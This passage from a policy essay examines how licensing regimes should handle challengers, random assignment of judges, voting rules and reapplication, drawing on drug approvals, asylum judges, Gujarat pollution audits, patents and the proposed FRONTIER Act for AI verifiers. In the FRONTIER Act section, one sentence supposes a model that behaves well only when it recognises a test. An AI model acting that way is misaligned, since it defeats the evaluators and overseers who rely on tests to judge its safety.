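| Considering everything, can the successful trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on a measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the reduction in amyloid. FDA officials had told the advisers the previous November that they were not relying on amyloid in this way, so the committee never voted on the argument used for approval. Three advisers resigned in protest.

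Massie had seen all the data, and the advisers had voted in public, but none of them could challenge the approval in court or force another vote. FDA staff have an internal procedure for scientific disputes. Ellis Unger, a senior official, used it in 2016 to contest the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, but the FDA commissioner deferred to the official who had approved it.

The effective opposition came from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which had to decide separately whether to cover aducanumab. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug, and most of the likely patients were on Medicare. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. The EU's medicines agency had recommended refusing it. In December 2022 the staff of two House committees called the FDA's process "rife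 with irregularities". They had found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails between the FDA and Biogen in a single year.

In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was abandoning aducanumab and ending the trial meant to confirm its benefit, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Without that trial's results, nobody can say for certain that the approval was wrong. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed patients' decline modestly in a large trial. But the FDA approved aducanumab before anyone had resolved the conflict between the drug's two earlier trials, and about 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, usually without serious symptoms.

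### Powers an official challenger needs

A challenger needs access to confidential evidence most, because she can't argue against data she hasn't seen. Utility advocates receive the company's filings automatically. The 2024 AI bill proposed a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, but one reader worried that confidentiality rules could stop the Deputy from acting. The law should give the challenger the same documents as the panel on the same day, and the right to order further tests.

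She also needs a budget that the officials she opposes don't control. NCEP (2022), a guide from a national council of state electricity officials, says that states fund advocates through state appropriations and fees on utility bills, among other ways. A fee on every applicant would be harder to cut after an unwelcome challenge than a yearly grant. The NRC estimates that challengers spend an average of $0.6 million on each contested case, so an office the size of a typical utility advocate's could contest two or three reactor licences a year. Katz and Schneider (2023) found that advocates now also have to follow working groups, task forces and legislative hearings, in addition to formal rate cases.

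Protected tenure is harder to guarantee in the federal government. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight officials who had sued. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal. Congress would have a better argument for protecting a challenger who can only argue and appeal, but drafters shouldn't count on courts accepting it.

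The licensing law has to give the challenger an explicit right to appeal. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that a Labor Department official who supervised a compensation scheme for dock workers could not appeal a ruling that, in the official's view, had given an injured worker too little. The Court reasoned that the official was not "adversely affected or aggrieved." A challenger relying on similar words in a licensing law would probably lose too. If the approval is irreversible, an appeal should also automatically stay it.

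A challenger who can force a second vote doesn't need to go to court. With aducanumab, the FDA's chief statistician might have been able to make the advisers vote on the amyloid argument before the agency could approve the drug. The agency would also have to answer the challenger's points in writing. Fremeth and colleagues warn that consumer advocates may achieve less in Britain, where regulators don't have to address their claims when explaining a decision.

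### Capture, ritual and divided responsibility

Companies can capture the official who argues against approval, just as they can capture a regulator. The official may hope for a job in the industry, or an administration friendly to the industry may appoint someone who never objects. Barring the official from working for applicants for some years after leaving the post would help with the first problem. Letting a legislative committee or a state attorney general choose the official would help with the second. Outside groups should keep their own right to object. Otherwise, a captured official would be worse than none, because the agency could cite her silence as evidence that the product was safe.

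If an official has to object to every application, decision-makers can also learn to discount her objections. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared small groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas. This is a reason to let the challenger choose her cases, as utility advocates do, and to hire people who have doubts about the technology.

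But a duty to oppose every application has the advantage that no dangerous one goes unchallenged because the challenger misjudged it. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 applications were unsafe, and the appeal board made independent mistakes. Suppose an official with access to the confidential data contests 80% of the wrong approvals, while outside groups contest 50%.

| Who takes approvals to the board | False approvals | False denials |
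|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0 | 180 |
| Outside groups, contesting half of wrong approvals and 5% of right ones | 2.6 | 187 |
| An official, contesting 80% of wrong approvals and 5% of right ones | 1.2 | 187 |
| An official who must contest every approval | 0.25 | 324 |

An official who must contest every approval prevents about one more false approval than an official who can choose which to contest, but causes 137 more false denials. The duty is worth imposing only if a false approval is at least about 144 times as bad as a false denial. A legislature could therefore let the official choose whether to contest most approvals, but require her to contest the few kinds that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

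Critics also worry that agency staff may check less carefully once finding faults is someone else's job, and that the challenger may assume the staff have done the routine checks. In the example, the official who can choose her cases leaves about a quarter of the panel's wrong approvals in place, so the panel would have to approve more than four times as many unsafe products before the results were worse with her than without her. The agency can therefore tolerate somewhat less careful checking, as long as she doesn't miss the same faults as the staff. It can discourage such carelessness by requiring reviewers to sign their recommendations before reading her objections.

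## Who sits on the panel and how it votes

Every objection to an approval, whether from an official or an outsider, goes to a panel of judges who can accept or ignore it. A licensing law has to settle who selects the judges, whether a random draw decides which of them hear a case, and how many must vote for an approval. A bad choice on one point can undo a good one on another. For example, an agency could draw judges at random for the weedkiller application, but from a pool that the industry had nominated. It could also appoint excellent judges but let the company choose which of them hear its case.

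### What a random draw prevents

Suppose four in five judges approve 5% of the unsafe products they see, and the rest approve 40%. If one judge decides, an unsafe product has a 12% chance of approval when the agency draws the judge at random, and a 40% chance when the company chooses. If three judges decide by majority vote, the chances fall to 4% and 35%. A random draw also stops an official from sending a disfavoured company to the most hostile judge, which gives some protection against the political abuse that Mowshowitz feared.

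Assigning cases to judges by lot makes the differences between judges easy to measure, though it doesn't make the lenient ones any stricter. Judges who receive similar mixes of cases should approve similar shares of them.

### Asylum judges and patent examiners

The best-known measurements come from American asylum cases, in which people who fear persecution at home ask to stay in the United States. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions at four levels of the asylum system, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Clerks assigned cases at random, so the researchers could compare officials in the same building who decided claims from people of the same nationality.

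In Miami, Colombian asylum applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and 88% before another. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. Applicants' chances also varied with their legal representation and the judge's gender and earlier career.

If the two Miami judges heard similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them, so at least one was wrong more than 40% of the time. The study can't show which judge was right. The stricter one may have been sending real refugees home, or the more generous one may have believed false stories.

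Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals, but not quotas. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky also warned against drastic remedies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. A quota would make judges' grant rates more similar without making their decisions more accurate, since a judge could meet it by refusing the wrong people. A licensing agency could instead have several judges decide the same past application and then discuss why their answers differ.

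Differences between judges can also grow. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a later analysis of court records, found that asylum decisions had come to depend more on which judge heard the case. It could not establish that pressure to clear the backlog was the cause.

Drawing judges at random does little to limit the power of whoever fills the pool, as the immigration courts have also shown since 2025. The Justice Department employs immigration judges, and it dismissed dozens of them that year. The government also authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. Clerks can still assign cases at random, but an applicant's chances now depend on whom the administration has removed and appointed.

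Patents are closer to licensing because officials judge a technical application. Usually one examiner decides whether an invention is new enough. In a 2020 study of start-ups' first patent applications, Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist compared companies that drew lenient examiners with those that drew strict ones. Companies that won a patent because they drew a lenient examiner had on average 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth over five years. A company would therefore have a strong motive to choose a lenient examiner if it could.

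Some of the leniency comes from working conditions. As examiners rise through the ranks, the patent office gives them less time for each application. In a 2017 study, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality. An agency that wants fewer false approvals should therefore check its judges' workload before concluding that it appointed the wrong people.

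Patent applications are assigned to examiners less randomly than some of this research assumes. In 2019, Righi and Simcoe showed that examiners specialise in particular technologies even within small units, and that the more specialised ones grant fewer patents. That makes comparisons between examiners less reliable. It also suggests that a licensing agency should choose panel members at random only from people who understand the product.

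### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

When regulators rely on private auditors, they often let each company choose and pay its own. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced this system for heavily polluting plants. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than taking the measurements would cost.

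Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around two large cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
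- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the rechecks.

To measure the old system, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some of the other plants. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit, often with a reading just below it. For example, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (tiny particles that damage people's health) when 59% did, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

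Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Accurate reports put those plants at the most risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

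The improvement can't be credited to random assignment alone, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. To isolate one part, the researchers would have needed a group of plants that got only that part. Their only evidence on a single part was that the second-year bonuses seemed to bring a further improvement, and that evidence did not come from a randomised comparison.

Random assignment alone would probably have done much less. At the old price, an honest auditor would have lost money by taking the measurements, and a plant could still have bribed whichever auditor was assigned. Rechecks alone might also have fallen short, because plants would have kept hiring auditors known for leniency.

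3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator had approved the changes and joined the study team. In 2015, the regulator made random assignment part of its audit rules.

The method works well for pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney about ten days later. A regulator can't use a second measurement to check an estimate that a product has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it can recheck the tests behind the estimate, for example by having another laboratory repeat them.

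### Breast implants in Europe

The European Union relies on private certifiers, called *notified bodies*, for most higher-risk medical devices. A government authorises them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify the quality system behind its silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspectors arrived.

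French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women in 65 countries had the implants, and removing them required another operation. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence that something was wrong.

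A randomly assigned certifier that announced its visits would probably also have missed the industrial silicone in PIP's implants, although the case is often told as a story about a manufacturer choosing its own certifier. An undercover investigation published by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* in 2012 gives more direct evidence about that choice. Reporters invented a hip implant with the faults of one that its maker had recently recalled, and found certifiers who were ready to approve it.

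Since 2021, a stricter EU regulation has required certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least every five years. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but they can't apply to two at once and must disclose earlier refusals. If a manufacturer withdraws an application, the certifier has to tell the other certifiers. These rules make it harder to hide a search for a lenient certifier, though a manufacturer can still start with the one it expects to be easiest.

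The stricter rules also left Europe with too few certifiers for the work. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, so that hospitals would not run out of them. If an AI law required independent assessment before there were enough qualified assessors, regulators would face the same choice between delaying safe products and relaxing the rules.

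### How many votes an approval needs

Suppose each of three judges approves 10% of unsafe products and 90% of safe ones, and the judges err independently. The last two columns are for 1,000 applications, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe products approved | Safe products approved | False approvals | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge sitting alone | 10% | 90% | 10 | 90 |
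| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% | 27.1 | 0.9 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% | 0.1 | 243.9 |

Majority voting produces fewer false approvals and fewer false denials than a single judge, because two people have to make the same mistake. Requiring unanimity to approve almost eliminates false approvals but refuses more than a quarter of safe products. Compared with majority voting, unanimity prevents 2.7 false approvals and causes about 219 more false denials, so it is the better rule if a false approval is more than 81 times as bad as a false denial. That break-even point falls to 9 if half of the applications are unsafe and rises to about 890 if only 1% are.

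Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave the general theory in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a "hierarchy", in which a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", in which any one unit can approve a project even if another has rejected it. A hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, so it works better when bad projects are common or very costly. Appeals by refused companies create a polyarchy, while appeals by challengers create something closer to a hierarchy.

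A regulator who wants fewer false approvals can also keep majority voting and tell each judge to be stricter. If test scores follow the same kind of bell curves as in the earlier appeals example, three stricter judges voting by majority can hold false approvals to 0.1% while refusing about 24% of safe products. At the same false approval rate, a unanimity rule refuses 27%, and a single judge would have to refuse 70%. Using three independent judges instead of one therefore prevents many more wrongful refusals than changing the voting rule does. Unanimity is easier to enforce, because an agency can count votes but can't easily check whether a judge has followed an instruction to be stricter.

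All these figures are too optimistic if the judges read the same evidence. Suppose each judge still approves 10% of unsafe products overall, but 5% of unsafe products have a defect that no test in the file could reveal, so all three judges approve them. The judges' other mistakes remain independent.

| Rule | Unsafe products approved, independent mistakes | Unsafe products approved, with hidden defects |
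|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

No voting rule can get the false approval rate below 5% here. For every 1,000 applications, unanimity prevents less than one false approval compared with majority voting, but causes 219 more false denials. Unanimity is therefore worth requiring only if a false approval is at least about 290 times as bad as a false denial. The agency would do better to pay for a different kind of test, or to let one panel member commission her own, than to require another vote on the same file.

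Judges may also influence one another. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues describe Richard Revesz's study of challenges to EPA rules in the D.C. Circuit, where panels of three judges decide by majority. A judge was significantly more likely to vote against a rule when at least two of the panel's three judges had been appointed by presidents from the party expected to oppose that rule. Harry Edwards, the court's chief judge, called Revesz's interpretation "bogus". If Revesz was right, though, the three votes are less independent than they seem.

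Requiring unanimity can even encourage a doubtful judge to vote yes. Her vote to approve matters only if both colleagues also approve, so she may assume that they have seen something she missed. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that this reasoning could make juries convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. In a laboratory test by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, many participants did vote against their own evidence, but wrongful convictions did not rise with jury size, although the theory predicted they would. A licensing panel can reduce the problem with little effort by having each judge write down a vote and reasons before hearing the others.

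### Who chooses the AI assessor?

In July 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors, including Rep. Lori Trahan, introduced a bill that would require private assessors to examine the largest AI developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls these assessors *independent verification organizations*. The requirement applies to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Rep. Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, said the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

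Each of these developers would hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed the catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad draft. The verifier would not issue permits, and an unfavourable report would not by itself block a release. But if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order.

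The bill resembles Gujarat's old system in the way it lets the developer choose, although it has stronger rules on independence:

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a flat fee | No specific rule for verifiers |
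| Rechecks | Not routine | A random 20% of readings | When the government orders one |
| Penalty for bad work | Possible loss of certification | The same, plus lower pay in the second year | Loss of licence |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write most of the independence rules, with 180 days to set requirements on conflicts of interest. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources, and nobody could get a licence without demonstrating independence from the AI industry. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says in its summary that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent.

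The FRONTIER Act also requires an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The developer may not make payment for that audit depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The bill has no such express ban for verifiers, who have the more important job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The Under Secretary could probably fill this gap through the rules on conflicts of interest. But even a verifier on a fixed fee might soften a report if the developer could replace it the following year.

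A verifier would lose its licence if it misled the government about its methods, seriously departed from them, lost its independence, or kept using obsolete tests. It would also lose the licence if a developer it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. People harmed in a catastrophe could generally sue the verifier only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused a death or serious injury, so losing the licence is the main penalty a careless verifier would face.

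This may not be enough. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from a developer and expects a critical report to cut its chance of keeping the contract from 90% to 40%. Honesty costs it $10 million on average. If it would lose a licence worth $100 million for softening a report, but the government has only a 5% chance of catching it, dishonesty costs $5 million on average. Raising the chance of detection to 20% would make honesty cheaper than dishonesty. So would taking away the developer's power to choose its verifier, because the verifier would no longer lose work by being critical.

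Supporters of the bill expect competition to help. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants verifiers to compete on their methods while the government revokes the licences of those whose work fails in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also praises the bill for not writing fixed technical standards into law.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version, in which developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Several authorised bodies would compete, with safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Competition is valuable when nobody yet knows the best way to test a model, but verifiers will compete to satisfy whoever hires them, and a developer may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. The threat of losing its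 licence is also a weak deterrent for a verifier when the risks are catastrophic, because the government may learn that the verifier was wrong only after a catastrophe.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* similarly criticises a proposal by OpenAI, calling it the weakest of three because developers would hire their own auditors, without a government licence or protections for the auditors' financial independence. The FRONTIER Act adds the licence and some protections but still lets developers choose their auditors. In the opinion article *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but argues that it still lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

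Congress could fix much of this without giving up competition. The government could license several verifiers, randomly assign each developer one with the right skills, and pay the verifiers from a fee on all developers. A developer could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest, such as an investment in a rival. Each verifier would keep its assignment for a few years, because it needs time to learn the developer's systems and every change gives more people access to sensitive information.

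The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. For these rechecks to work as they did in Gujarat, a different verifier would have to do them, and some would have to happen at random instead of after an incident. They should also cover unfavourable reports. A verifier can lose its licence for missing a danger but not simply for exaggerating one, so once it no longer needs to please the developer, it may start to warn too often.

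*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists the many tasks the Under Secretary's office would have to perform, from licensing verifiers to receiving incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so an administration that wanted lenient assessments could get them by licensing lenient verifiers. Choosing verifiers at random from that pool would not prevent this. Requiring expert panels to advise on each licence, and publishing their advice, would make such leniency harder to hide. The bill provides for such panels but doesn't say that the Under Secretary must follow their advice.

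For an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, the law could require two verifiers to agree. If each passes 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will pass 1% of the unsafe models and 81% of the safe ones. If they share the 5% blind spot from the earlier example, both will pass 5.3% of the unsafe ones. Verifiers who use the same public tests could easily share a blind spot, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass both. The government should therefore choose two verifiers that use different methods.

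These changes would need a new vote in Congress, which had not passed even the original version. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for the committee to take up the bill in September. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then change who picks the verifier.

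## Applying again after a refusal

A refused company can also get a second decision by filing a new application, and often it should. If the weedkiller company changes its formula so that less of the chemical reaches the groundwater, or submits four years of well data instead of two, the old refusal no longer decides the case. Filing the same studies again in the hope of getting three different judges is resubmission shopping.

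Many repeat applications add a new study that has little to do with why the company was refused. A workable test is whether the new material, if it holds up, would remove a reason the first panel gave. Agencies can apply this test only if their panels write down their reasons.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each panel wrongly approves 5% of unsafe products, and a company with an unsafe product applies five times to panels whose mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the company has a 23% chance of getting a licence.

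To hold the total at 5%, each panel could approve only about 1% of unsafe products. If test scores follow the bell curves used earlier for appeals, a panel this strict would refuse 43% of safe products on the first try, compared with 20% before. A large company can make up for this by reapplying, but a small one with money for only one application can't.

The next table follows the 1,000 applications from the earlier examples, 100 of which are for unsafe products. Each panel approves 5% of unsafe products and refuses 20% of safe ones, and every refused company resubmits the same application. The last column gives the break-even point, or how many times worse a false approval must be than a false denial before that round of applications does more harm than good.

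| Try | Applications | Share that are unsafe | Extra false approvals | False denials corrected | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 275 | 35% | 4.8 | 144 | 30 |
| Third | 126 | 71% | 4.5 | 29 | 6 |
| Fourth | 93 | 92% | 4.3 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Fifth | 83 | 98% | 4.1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Letting refused applicants apply a second time corrects many wrongful refusals. By the fifth application, nearly all the safe products already have licences, so allowing a fifth makes sense only if wrongly approving a product is less harmful than wrongly denying one.

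Academic publishing allows unlimited tries. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience*, a researcher's account of submissions from 2019 to 2023, reports that journals accepted 53.8% of submissions but eventually accepted 89.4% of manuscripts. One journal rejected a paper without review, then reviewed it and published a revised version after someone resubmitted it unchanged by mistake. Unlimited tries are tolerable in science because a weak published paper usually does limited harm.

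### The same panel or a new one

The 23% figure holds only if mistakes are independent from one application to the next. If the same judges always gave the same answer to the same file, the company's chance of approval would stay at 5% however often it applied. A new panel brings judges with different tolerances for risk. In the last section's example, one judge in five was lenient, and a judge drawn at random approved 12% of unsafe products. A company that drew a new judge for each of five applications would have a 47% chance of getting an unsafe product approved at least once.

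Sending every application back to the first panel removes this advantage, but it is hard on a company with a better product. Judges who have refused something in writing may interpret new evidence in light of their first view. The company then needs stronger evidence to change their minds than it would need to persuade a new panel.

As a compromise, the EU's medicines agency lets a company whose drug was refused ask the same committee for a re-examination, with different members leading it and no new data. According to *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, companies requested re-examination for 12 of 16 drugs refused between 2021 and 2025. The committee refused seven again, and the companies withdrew the other five.

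Those figures evidently leave out refusals that the committee reversed, so they make a second look seem more hopeless than it is. The committee refused the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in July 2024 but recommended it that November for a narrower group of patients, who faced less risk of bleeding in the brain. The drug's maker had accepted this safer use, which gave the committee a good reason to change its answer.

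### Flibanserin

The FDA approved flibanserin, a daily pill for women distressed by low sexual desire, on its third application. Its first developer, Boehringer Ingelheim, applied in 2009. The FDA's advisers voted unanimously against approval, and the agency refused the application in August 2010.

The two refusal letters are in FDA's *Other Action Letters* (2015). In the first, the agency explained that women on the drug in two trials had more satisfying sexual events, but their desire, recorded daily in an electronic diary, had not clearly improved. A separate questionnaire gave better results, but the FDA would not let the company substitute it for the measure the company had chosen in advance. The agency asked for another trial and for studies of the drug's interactions with alcohol and other medicines.

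Boehringer sold the drug to a start-up, Sprout, which applied again in March 2013. The company said it had added 14 studies and more than 3,000 new patients, Fierce Biotech reported. The FDA now accepted that the drug had a consistent but modest effect. The share of women who responded was about 10 percentage points higher on the drug than on a placebo. But the agency was "not convinced" that this benefit outweighed the risks, which included fainting, low blood pressure and sleepiness. In the alcohol study, 23 of the 25 participants were men. The FDA refused again in September 2013 and asked Sprout to look for a group of women who benefited more, and to test whether the drug impaired driving the next morning.

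Sprout disputed the decision within the FDA. According to Citeline's *Sprout's Female Desire Drug*, the company said the agency then requested three small safety studies but not the work on effectiveness. Sprout also looked for political support. Perrone (2015), in *After lobbying push, drugmaker resubmits women's sex pill*, described a campaign called Even the Score, backed by Sprout and other companies developing similar drugs, which presented the lack of a "female Viagra" as a women's rights issue. Its petition gained almost 25,000 supporters, four members of Congress wrote to the FDA, and women's and consumer groups met with officials.

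Sprout filed its third application in February 2015, with a driving study that found no impairment the next morning. The advisers voted 18–6 for approval that June, according to *FDA approves first treatment for sexual desire disorder*. The FDA approved flibanserin in August, but required its most prominent type of warning and set special conditions for prescribers and pharmacists.

FDAnews' *Addyi Sexual Desire Drug Received Dissent From Reviewers Before Approval* reported that some FDA reviewers still thought the benefit too small for the risks. Hylton Joffe, who headed the responsible division, replied that three trials had consistent results, that women had no other approved drug for the condition, and that the warnings would control the danger from alcohol. He and his colleagues later defended the decision in a medical journal. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA sheds light on flibanserin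 approval*, they also cited reassuring trial data on how women would use the drug in practice.

The second application was a proper one, since Sprout brought much of the evidence the FDA had asked for. The third is harder to classify. It answered a real safety question about driving, but it relied on the same evidence of benefit that the FDA had found insufficient in 2013. Either the new safety data decided a close case, or officials became more willing to accept the same risk, and nobody can tell how much the lobbying contributed.

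The FDA's rules should have prevented a weak reapplication. In both letters, the agency warned that a company had to address every listed fault and that a partial response would not start a new review. But by Sprout's account, the internal dispute led the FDA to shorten the list. Requiring new evidence does little to prevent weak reapplications if applicants can negotiate what evidence they must provide.

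Allowing Sprout to reapply also exposed a mistake by the FDA. In the 2013 letter, the agency linked sedation with 74% of injury reports among women on flibanserin and 37% among those on a placebo. In September 2015 it corrected those figures to 21% and 6%. The corrected figures still counted against the drug, but such an error might have led the agency to refuse another applicant.

People still disagree about whether the FDA was wrong to approve flibanserin (Addyi). In 2019, after further studies in women, the agency relaxed its absolute ban on drinking alcohol while taking the drug. epocrates' *Addyi now approved for low sexual desire in postmenopausal women* (2025) reports that the FDA extended the approval to postmenopausal women under 65 in December 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen still lists flibanserin as a drug not to use, according to its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills.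 Allowing a third application was at least a tolerable risk, because a woman who feels faint can stop taking the pill and the FDA can withdraw the drug.

### Publishing the refusals

For decades the FDA treated its refusal letters as confidential, so the public mostly learned about them from the companies. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis by FDA researchers of 61 letters. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusal, of which the companies' press releases mentioned 93. When the agency had asked for a new trial, companies left this out about 40% of the time.

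In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters about products it had since approved. In September it added 89 about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly. It stopped releasing them in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a petition. BioSpace reported that the company wanted notice before each release and 10 days to contest it. Its lawyers warned of "competitive harm", according to Fierce Biotech. The FDA resumed the releases in July and proposed a formal rule. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have stopped again.

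The published refusal letters are more useful to doctors, investors and foreign regulators than to FDA staff, who already know what their agency refused. When a drug is refused more than once, readers can now compare the letters to see what the company fixed between applications. Fierce Biotech reported that one letter in the July 2026 batch was the third refusal of a drug combination from Hengrui and Elevar. Publication also makes it harder for officials to drop a demand quietly, as the FDA apparently did with flibanserin.

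Publishing refusal letters has moderate drawbacks. It may reveal something useful to a company's rivals, and agency staff have to remove trade secrets first. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had favoured publishing the letters, said the work of removing trade secrets was why the agency didn't do so in his time. A new licensing agency could avoid most of this work by writing its reasons in a public document and putting confidential details in an annex.

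### Oklo

The start-up Oklo applied in March 2020 to build a very small reactor in Idaho, with an output of about 1.5 megawatts. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which components were important for safety. Oklo had not met its burden of proof, but the agency had not found the reactor dangerous. The denial was "without prejudice", meaning that Oklo could apply again.

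That September, Oklo gave the NRC's staff a plan for discussing its next application before filing it. It also enlarged the design in several steps, to 75 megawatts. In July 2025 the staff finished checking a draft of the first part of the new application and found no significant gaps that would stop them from accepting it for review. Unlimited reapplication worked well up to this point. Oklo learned from the refusal what was missing, and no reactor ran in the meantime. But the new reactor is about 50 times as powerful as the old one, so it needs its own accident analysis.

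In 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme in which the department, rather than the NRC, authorises test reactors. The department selected Oklo's Idaho plant that August, and Oklo decided to seek the department's authorisation first and an NRC licence for commercial operation later. In another order, Trump told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the department had tested successfully.

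A company that the NRC has refused can go to the Department of Energy for approval of a test reactor, and that approval could then help it with the NRC. This differs from ordinary shopping for a regulator because the government created the second route and a working test reactor would produce real evidence. The NRC should therefore use the department's measurements but make its own judgment of the risk.

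### Patents

An American patent examiner can't refuse an invention for good. After a "final" rejection, the applicant can pay for continued examination, usually by the same examiner, or file a linked application called a continuation. There is no fixed limit on how often an applicant can do either. Carley, Hegde and Marco studied 2.15 million applications filed from 1996 to 2005. Examiners allowed 11% at the first decision and 56% in the end, or 71% counting continuations.

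Much of this increase is legitimate, because patent applicants usually narrow their claims after a rejection, much as a drug company might accept approval for a narrower group of patients. But Lemley and Moore argued in 2004 that applicants can also wear the examiner down. Returning a case to the same official makes the attempts less independent, but it doesn't keep that official from getting worn down.

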